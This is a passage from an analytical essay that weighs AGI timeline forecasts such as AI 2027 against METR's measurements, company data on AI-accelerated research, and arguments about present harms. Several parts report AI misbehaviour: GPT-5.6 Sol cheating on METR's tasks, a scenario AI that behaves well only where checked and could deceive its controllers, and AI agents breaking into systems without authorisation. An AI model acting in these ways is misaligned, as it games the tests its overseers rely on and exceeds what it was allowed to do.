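Todd calls the company heads only a little too optimistic, and says that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. In the AI Futures Project's terms, that is a pace of 0.33 to 1 (own calculation), where 0.33 means that the predictions took three times as long as stated. *AI 2027*, at 0.65 to 0.9, falls within this range. It predicted faster progress than occurred, while most experts underestimated progress on near-term measures. None of these comparisons covers AGI itself, on which the groups differ most.

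### The reports that AI 2027 had been postponed

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, had from the start called the scenario a work of fiction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he concluded that AGI was not coming during President Trump's second term and that the United States had built its national policy around a fantasy.

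Kokotajlo's new date doesn't support such a firm conclusion. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a forecaster whose median is 2030 can still see a substantial chance of AGI in 2028. Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade, but a median around 2030 implies close to even odds that it will.

More coverage followed when the group published its new model at the end of the year. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a version of a *Guardian* story, contrasts the old forecast of 2027 for fully autonomous coding with the new one of the early 2030s, and gives 2034 for superintelligence. The article measures the delay from 2027, although it mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and quotes Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than that at publication.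 The headline of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) gives a similar impression.

The AI Futures Project published a list of the mistakes. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old most likely year with new medians, and had also taken the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's. The site was using Lifland's settings, which gave later dates. The group had noted this in the site's explanatory text, but it changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings to avoid further confusion. The group says it wrote to each publication and that only one replied, denying that its article contained any error.

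The articles correctly reported that the forecasters had moved their dates later, and they exaggerated only a little about Lifland, whose median for AGI had gone from 2031 to 2035. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years. By April 2026 both had moved their dates earlier, which the AI Futures Project announced under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November, a year after Marcus's article, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as writing that the intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all". The scenario's 2027 events were still in the future both times, so neither announcement could show whether the original forecast was right.

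## Whether the measurements reflect real work

In November 2026 METR reported that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, while Naam argued that AI at OpenAI and Google could reliably do only research tasks that take a few minutes. Both relied on measurements, so whether they contradict each other depends on what those numbers measure. The first measurements to examine are time horizons, which most of the forecasts are based on.

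### How METR calculates a time horizon

No single test is both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR combined three sets of tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest set has 66 single steps in a software developer's work, each of which takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. A much harder set, RE-Bench, contains tasks on which most human experts can make some progress in eight hours.

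METR places all the tasks on one scale according to how long they take a skilled person. One task is to write functions that match payments across currencies and time zones without processing any payment twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

METR then has an AI attempt the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. Let h be the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

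P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%. It reaches 80% at a task length of h ÷ 4^(1/β), so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be much wider. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is almost 11, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6 (own calculation). How much of an advance Opus 4.5 was therefore depends on the success rate used.

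Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care with which METR had collected its problems but thought the whole exercise was flawed because it measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Marking the r's in "strawberry" takes a person a few seconds, and he doubted that AI which struggled with that would soon handle most messy hour-long tasks. METR's scale also doesn't distinguish between tasks that take a person a long time because they involve a lot of routine typing and tasks that take just as long because they need one rare insight.

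METR has since looked for the same trend on nine other benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. METR's *Featured Research* describes the rates of improvement as generally similar to the original seven-month doubling time. This makes it less likely that the trend is limited to METR's programming tasks. But in all of these benchmarks, somebody prepared the task and decided in advance what counts as success.

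Passing a test is also easier than producing work that somebody wants. METR asked maintainers of several software projects to review fixes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. All the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, according to METR's *Notes*. At that rate, an agent whose fixes pass the tests 80% of the time would produce an acceptable fix about 40% of the time (own calculation). METR adds that agents might do better with human feedback, which programmers normally give them.

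### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR removed flawed tasks and added longer ones. The new collection had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only a few of these and estimated the times for the rest. Hiring experts for several days is expensive, and many of them give up.

METR has so few long tasks that a handful of lucky or unlucky attempts can move the curve a long way. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the statistical range was over 20 hours, about four times the central estimate, and METR thought this was probably noise. If an AI succeeds at nearly all of METR's tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, where there are no results to check it against.

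METR has nearly reached this point. In May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Counting it as success credits the AI with work it didn't do, but counting it as failure may penalise an AI that could have done the work honestly. The two results are about 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling (own calculation).

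The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons of the latest models. In January METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. It corrected its calculations in March, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in April that the trend "has its flaws" but still considered it the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding.

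### Trials of AI's effect on programmers

A time horizon describes an AI working alone. METR has also developed an *expenditure horizon*, which compares the cost of AI agents and people doing the same work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that this measure provides very little information about how much AI speeds up human researchers. Measuring that speedup requires comparing people who have AI with people who don't.

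METR ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 jobs that needed doing on open-source software they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each job. Without the draw, developers might have used AI mainly on easy jobs, making it look more useful than it is. METR (2026) summarises the result as a 20% slowdown, or an uplift of about 0.83x. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%.

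This is good evidence about early 2025, about experts working on familiar code, and about how badly people judge their own speed, but it is weaker evidence about later tools. One participant, a developer of the website LessWrong, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that models had improved strikingly since the trial began in February. The developer could accept having been slowed down then, but found it much harder to believe that this would still happen a few months later.

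In August 2025 METR started a second trial with more developers and newer tools. It estimated that AI made developers from the first trial about 1.2 times as fast and new recruits 1.04 times as fast, but neither result ruled out no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers didn't want to work without AI, so they refused to take part or kept some of their tasks out of the trial.

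These refusals probably lowered the estimate. Suppose a developer has two jobs that each take an hour without AI, and AI makes one 3 times as fast and the other 1.1 times as fast. The combined uplift is about 1.6x, but if the developer keeps the first job out of the trial to avoid the risk of doing it by hand, the trial measures 1.1x (own calculation). The example shows the direction of the error but not its size, so METR's result is compatible with an uplift of 1.3x or 2x.

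### Why people report bigger gains

In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers one question about how much AI increased their speed and three about how much it increased the value of what they produced (METR, 2026). The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Gains in speed and value can differ a lot. A researcher who uses AI to make ten charts in the time two used to take is working five times as fast, but the last eight charts may be worth little. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as people reported.

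Anthropic's staff report much larger productivity gains. In April 2026, when they were using Mythos Preview, they reported an average of 4x. By October, people using the company's best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

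Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. After the 4x result, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question was and how long people spent on it. Redwood wanted Anthropic either to give its own estimate of the true figure or to stop publishing the survey.

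Surveys and trials give different results partly because people misjudge their own speed. Those in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. But surveys and trials also cover different people and different work. Anthropic's researchers have better models than the public and almost unlimited use of them. They can also choose work that AI is good at, whereas a developer in a trial has to do the tasks on a list. A trial that measures time per task misses the benefit of that choice, while a survey includes it but relies on each person's guess about what they would have achieved without AI.

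Records of output don't rely on people's guesses about their own speed, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding 8 times as much code a day to its software as they had before AI. Some of that code wouldn't have been worth writing by hand, so people's productivity rose by less than eightfold. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implied an uplift above 2x for individual researchers. His argument is a useful check on the surveys, though it assumes that the extra code was worth something.

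Even if the 12x figure were accurate, Anthropic's research as a whole would go only about twice as fast if 45% of the work, such as waiting for experiments to run, didn't speed up (own calculation).

### AI on the companies' own research tasks

In September 2026 OpenAI published figures showing how often its AI succeeded at real research tasks inside the company, by task length and by month from January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI extended its series in November using a revised method. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these figures show benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do.

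He calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task on which AI succeeds 80% of the time, was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. To compare this with the benchmarks, he uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon on METR's tasks doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This predicts a horizon 41 times as long as the real one at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours (own calculation). He estimates that the original *AI 2027* path is off by a factor of more than 100.

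Everyone expected some gap, because METR times people who don't know the code. Naam credits the forecasters with seeing the problem, but the gaps he reports are much wider than the usual estimate of up to tenfold. Lifland had allowed for more than tenfold when he set the required horizon at ten years.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling (own calculation). If AI were improving as fast on real tasks as on METR's, Naam's data would only push the forecast dates back by a couple of years, so his claim about growth is more important. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results for January to July as flat. In November he found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown from June to October, but far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

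An 80% success threshold makes real tasks look especially hard, because some failures have nothing to do with task length. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible, perhaps because their instructions are contradictory. The AI then has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve where β is 1, this reduces the 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and on a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, to about an eleventh (own calculation). Naam tried to correct for this by allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the AI's tools, which makes his figure for OpenAI higher than the company's own. He says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much.

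A harder problem is that researchers choose which tasks to give the AI. As models improve, people probably give them vaguer and more difficult work of the same length, since they no longer need to check whether the AI can do easier tasks. The success rate could then stay flat even as the AI improved. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, but it leaves out most of the messiness of real work.

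OpenAI drew a much more optimistic conclusion from its own research. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, does well-specified tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a horizon of 16 minutes because people direct the system. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. An AI that needs help this often can be very useful to a researcher, but it could not run a laboratory unsupervised.

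### What METR found inside Anthropic

Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark results for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. They interviewed about 15 key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of their public report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including the conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

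The main measurement was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By Naam's rule of thumb, and assuming that a point means the same on both indexes, the doubling time of the 80% horizon would have fallen from four months to two (own calculation). METR can't test this with its own tasks because they are already too short.

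| METR's finding | Strength | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | 95% interval of 1.5–2.8x; 1.1–2.9x under other assumptions about how hard the tests are | The published scores |
| Faster growth in training computing didn't cause this | "Confident" | Almost nothing, because Anthropic redacted the evidence |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | A guess | Part of the evidence |
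| No major bottleneck in the next 12 months | Not confident | Very little |

Much of the acceleration is visible only in unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7x, and adding the newer models raised it to 1.9x. Mowshowitz writes that from the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate.

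In the interviews, one researcher said that coding an idea and getting the experiment to run used to take a day or two, and that with AI he now tries ideas he would once have skipped. Some people give an agent ten ideas at once to build and test. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

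METR listed reasons why its estimate might be wrong in either direction. The AECI consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 would be an acceleration of about 1.45x (own calculation). Naam similarly argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR ruled out only one such input, training compute, as the cause, and agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

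However, the index may miss progress in AI's ability to do research. In Anthropic's August risk report, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the AECI, which Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* to be about a month's progress. But on a test of how well AI can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and neglected its general skills.

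### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Their agreement let METR publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on it, and METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

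Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

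This is a reasonable worry for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the company is also about to sell shares to the public, which makes the worry convenient. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible and contrasts it with OpenAI's openness. According to Mother Jones, critics have questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw.

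METR also reviewed the August risk report and criticised its host, Anthropic, saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR and Anthropic both leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't reached it by mid-July, but METR thought it possible that it had. After reading the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR said Anthropic now appeared to have crossed it.

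The redactions matter most for the forecasts. Lifland and his colleagues shortened their dates because of the 1.7x speed-up, which combines the 1.9x and 80% figures. Outsiders can compare the 1.9x with published scores, but METR calls the 80% a guess. Readers who don't trust METR's judgement therefore have a reason to think Anthropic's progress has sped up, but much less reason to think AI caused it.

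### Where the evidence conflicts

Naam's horizons and METR's report can both be right about how much AI can do today. Suppose an agent succeeds at only 40% of tasks that would take a researcher four hours, and that explaining each task and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the researcher tries the agent on every task and does the 60% that fail by hand, the average task takes 2 hours 44 minutes. That is an uplift of almost 1.5x (own calculation), even though the agent's 80% horizon is far below four hours. The gain is larger if the researcher runs several agents at once. A short horizon is therefore much stronger evidence that people are still needed than that AI isn't helping them.

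The two do conflict on growth. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the work itself, not just help with it, so the forecasts for 2027 depend on AI quickly getting better at long, poorly specified work with little supervision. METR's main measurement covers well-specified tasks. OpenAI's data come closer to that kind of work, and Naam reads them as showing slow improvement. Anyone who expects full automation next year has to explain why improvement will speed up sharply or why the changing mix of tasks hides the true rate.

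OpenAI's November report also complicates the claim that AI use caused Anthropic's acceleration. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to the AECI, even though many of its employees were each using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. If heavy AI use had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, we would expect a clearer effect at OpenAI. Perhaps Anthropic's internal models are more useful for research, or perhaps, as Naam argues, part of its acceleration was catching up.

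METR thinks a controlled experiment, with the same researchers working with and without AI, would be extremely informative, but it would be hard to organise. The developers METR approached for its last trial were already turning it down because they didn't want to work without AI, and Anthropic's researchers, who report gains of 12x, would give up more by working without it.

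## What the forecasts say about benefits and present harms

Critics who say AGI forecasts neglect present harms often add that forecasters dwell on benefits nobody can check. The best-known texts differ a lot in how much they discuss present harms and benefits. The heads of two AI companies wrote essays about how much good AI could do, while the AI Futures Project has written mainly about how it could go wrong.

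### What the writers promise

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), by the head of Anthropic, gives the most detailed forecast of benefits. Amodei thinks powerful AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into the five to ten years after its arrival, or 10 to 20 times the usual speed (own calculation). He expects AI to help cure most diseases, treat mental illness and speed up growth in poor countries, though he adds that sharing the gains fairly would take deliberate effort. He says people often take him for a pessimist because he talks so much about risks, but he does so because he sees them as the only obstacle to a very good future. According to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei later wrote a follow-up about the dangers, so the first essay gives only half of his argument.

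In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2025) is more reassuring. He wrote that the takeoff had started and was so far much less weird than it seemed it should be. He acknowledged that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but expected people to find new things to do. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his conclusion that "we'll all get better stuff".

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) slightly overstates Altman's thesis when it sums it up as "AI is all upside". Altman mentions lost jobs, and he calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term impulses. He also says that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, but people who live beside a data centre can't learn anything from that figure about their own bills or water supply.

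Readers with very different views of AI were wary of Altman's essay. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince people everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a pro-growth newsletter, calls him hardly a disinterested observer and suggests he meant to persuade as well as inform.

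*AI 2027* is mainly about danger. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone. In the other, as the AI Futures Project summarises it, superintelligence obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials, who mostly use their power well and release the AI to the public. Rapid growth and prosperity follow, but only because this small committee is benevolent. Earlier in the story, the gains go largely to investors. In the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario, AI companies' revenues triple over 2025 and the leading company's valuation reaches $1 trillion.

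The boldest economic figure comes from *AI 2040* (2026), also known as Plan A, a scenario by the same group, the AI Futures Project, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A reader on the project's blog quoted a footnote in which the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is about 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months (own calculation). According to the footnote, growth would be faster still without the plan's severe limits on AI and robots, so the plan gives up some of the benefits for safety.

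In the same footnote, the average person also becomes about 200 times richer, partly because of a payment called the Citizen's Dividend. But with a stable population, average wealth rises in proportion to total wealth even if a few people own everything, so what the typical person gets depends on the dividend. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that in the plan only 8% of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s. If a government cut the dividend, most people would have no wages to live on.

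Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is mainly about national security. The benefit it describes is an economic and military lead over China for the United States and its allies.

| Text | Purpose | Benefits promised | Harms and dangers mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | To sketch the upside of AI | A century of progress in 5–10 years; cures for most diseases | Risks in general, as the obstacle to these benefits; unequal shares |
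| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | To predict accurately | Growth and prosperity in one of two endings | Bungled tasks, invented citations, abusive chatbots, hacking, help with bioweapons, loss of control |
| *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) | To inform and persuade, as Faster, Please! reads it | "Better stuff" for everyone | Lost jobs, addictive social media feeds |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) | To recommend a course of action | 200-fold growth in ten years | Loss of control, unprepared governments, concentrated power, mass job loss |

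The criticism that forecasts stress speculative benefits applies much more to the two executives' essays than to *AI 2027*. It also partly applies to Plan A, although people usually consider its authors pessimists.

A promised cure is no more speculative than a forecast catastrophe, since both depend on AI that nobody has built. But critics have a particular reason to distrust the promises, because a company can use them to excuse damage it is doing now. Altman weighs better products against lost jobs, but the programmer who loses work in 2026 may not be the customer who enjoys the products in 2035. Someone who shares Amodei's hopes could reply that if AI is delayed, patients will die of diseases it might have cured. That reply supports going faster only if the cures are likely and speed doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, and Amodei himself thinks the risks could prevent the benefits.

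### Present harms in AI 2027

*AI 2027* discusses ordinary AI systems more than its critics' summaries suggest, mostly in the chapters on 2025 and 2026.

In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, coding and research agents begin to transform those professions in mid-2025, and workers find ways to automate the routine parts of their jobs in early 2026. By the end of 2026, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Later, people who dislike the leading AI company outnumber those who like it by almost 40 percentage points. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, the American and Chinese governments pursue full automation over public objections, and AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029.

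The authors therefore expected job losses and public resistance to them. But the story mostly follows the company, its AI and the government, so readers learn little about what happens to the unemployed programmers.

The scenario presents unreliable agents mainly as funny, describing social media in mid-2025 as full of tasks that agents have bungled in hilarious ways. In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project judged this description broadly accurate, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it had expected. The passage doesn't consider the serious harm an agent could do by making a mistake with someone's medicine or benefits claim. A footnote predicts that people will approve each purchase at first and later let small ones go through automatically. So they would catch fewer mistakes as they came to trust agents more.

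The passages on hacking and biological weapons are more serious. The training that makes the fictional Agent-1 good at writing code and browsing the web also makes it a good hacker, and the model could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons. The company reassures the government that the AI will refuse malicious requests, but its researchers can't tell whether the AI is honest or has only learned to behave well where they can check.

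The scenario treats current failures such as flattery and invented citations as evidence that training hasn't made chatbots honest. A much more powerful AI with the same flaw could deceive the people trying to control it. The scenario therefore describes how flattery affects researchers, whereas someone worried about present harms would ask what a flattering chatbot does to a lonely teenager.

*AI 2027* treats several things that critics count as harms as inputs. The AI learns from roughly one internet's worth of text, and this passage doesn't discuss whether the writers agreed. American data centres add over 5 gigawatts of power demand during 2025. *AI 2027* uses the figure to show how fast the industry is growing, while people living near a data centre would ask about their electricity. The fictional company also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks to train its AI. *AI 2027*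 puts the cost at about $4 billion a year for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. Their job is very different from that of the workers the Stochastic Parrots authors had in mind, who are traumatised by filtering AI output.

The forecasters and their critics have much the same worry about concentrated power. Gebru and her co-authors wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, and *AI 2027* describes a future in which almost nobody does. At one point in the story, only 200 of the company's researchers, 50 government officials and some spies know about the most advanced AI. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow and too poorly informed to intervene. The company cites the danger of its AI as a reason to keep the public uninformed.

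### The prediction about chatbot incidents

*AI 2027* also makes a fairly definite prediction that one kind of present harm would stop. By late 2025 in its story, ordinary use of AI no longer leads to incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Its two examples are Google's Gemini telling a user to die, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, declaring its love for a journalist and threatening other users. A footnote limits the prediction to incidents that the user didn't provoke.

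In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project later listed this as "a potential counterexample" and agreed that it was as extreme as the earlier incidents. But the group did not settle whether it was a counterexample, because users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour but not all of it.

A firmer verdict would have been fair. The prediction was that there would be no such incidents, so the part of Grok's output that users didn't prompt is enough to count against it. Dividing the blame between Grok and its users also leaves out xAI, which had recently instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. "Stochastic Parrots" holds builders responsible for what their systems produce, so by its argument xAI is to blame whether or not users prompted the output.

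The forecasters excluded provoked incidents because unprovoked behaviour reveals more about what training has done to an AI. But the exclusion makes the prediction a poor guide to how many people chatbots hurt, since that number could keep growing even if chatbots stopped abusing people unprompted. The prediction would leave out the images in which Grok undressed women and children, all of which users requested, and the deaths that families have blamed on chatbots, which followed long conversations in which the victims took part.

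### Whether a forecast has to cover present harms

Kokotajlo and colleagues can defend *AI 2027* against the charge that it neglects present harms by pointing to their stated goal, which is predictive accuracy. They call it "not a recommendation or exhortation" and add in a footnote that they hope the events it depicts never happen. A hurricane forecast leaves out house fires, even in a year when fires kill more people than storms, because including them wouldn't make the storm's predicted path more accurate.

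The scenario is harder to defend this way than the timelines model because it was also meant to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures. Rodriguez and Cox mention Vice President JD Vance among its readers. A weather office that advised a city on its whole safety budget would have to consider fires. People who learn about AI from the scenario will probably see the main problems as stolen models, a race with China and secrecy inside one company. Learning about it from the arrests in Detroit would lead them to start with what software the police buy and how officers check its results.

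Neither scenario writers nor their critics can avoid this kind of selection. A policymaker could learn a lot about face-matching software from *The AI Con*, but very little about what to do if AI began to automate AI research.

The defence doesn't apply to Plan A, which is a recommendation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a "wish list" and treats it as a minimum standard for judging politicians' AI proposals. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists problems the plan is meant to reduce, including loss of control, governments having too little time to make policy, concentrated power and massive job loss. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that AI development should take many years, perhaps a decade, not one. Slower development would give workers and governments more time to adjust, so the plan does address one harm that may already have begun, job loss.

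According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the central claim of AI 2040 is that, if superintelligence is coming soon, governments need a treaty on computing power instead of companies' voluntary promises. Such a treaty would do little about face-matching software or apps that undress people in photographs, because neither needs much computing power. That would be a serious gap if governments used the plan as a standard for all AI policy, but it isn't a flaw in a plan to delay superintelligence.

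A reader who admired Plan A questioned another of its assumptions in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. The plan assumes that by 2028 political leaders will have accepted that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy has to reflect competition with China. The reader thought most politicians regard AI and China as separate issues, and also noticed that the plan never considers the American government taking over the AI companies. Detailed scenarios are persuasive partly because each step follows from the one before, which makes it easy to overlook the options a scenario leaves out.

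### Forecast risks that have become incidents

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its prediction about hacking. It thought AI was very good at helping people hack but was unsure how well it could hack on its own. Later that year, a risk that forecasters had written about became a present harm when AI agents broke into computer systems without authorisation, including some that belonged to outside organisations.

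Both camps can cite these intrusions as support. The forecasters see them as examples of AI pursuing a goal in ways nobody asked for, while the AI Now Institute's researchers blame companies that failed to follow standard security practice. These explanations can both be right, because an intrusion happens only if an agent attempts it and a company's security leaves an opening.

Junior programmers are a less certain case. *AI 2027* predicted turmoil in their job market in late 2026. By August 2026 economists had measured a wide employment gap among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, though other causes may explain part of it. Biological weapons are still a forecast risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised their risk levels for what their models could contribute to such weapons, as the scenario led readers to expect, but a higher risk level doesn't mean that an attack has occurred.

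Whether a text leaves out a documented harm therefore depends partly on when it was published. In April 2025 it was reasonable to treat break-ins by autonomous agents as a future harm, but a list of present harms published now would be incomplete without them.

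## Whether attention to AGI draws attention away from present harms

The claim that talk of AGI distracts from present harms is causal, so unequal coverage alone doesn't prove it. A newspaper that often writes about extinction and rarely about wrongful arrests might have ignored the arrests anyway. An essay in Noema says talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers. The best evidence concerns the public, because researchers can run experiments on newspaper readers but not on parliaments.

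### What the headline experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited all of them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so readers can check that they didn't invent any to fit the results.

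Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

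The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
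| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

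P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment allows for the number of tests, since 69 tests would give three or four results below 0.05 by chance (own calculation).

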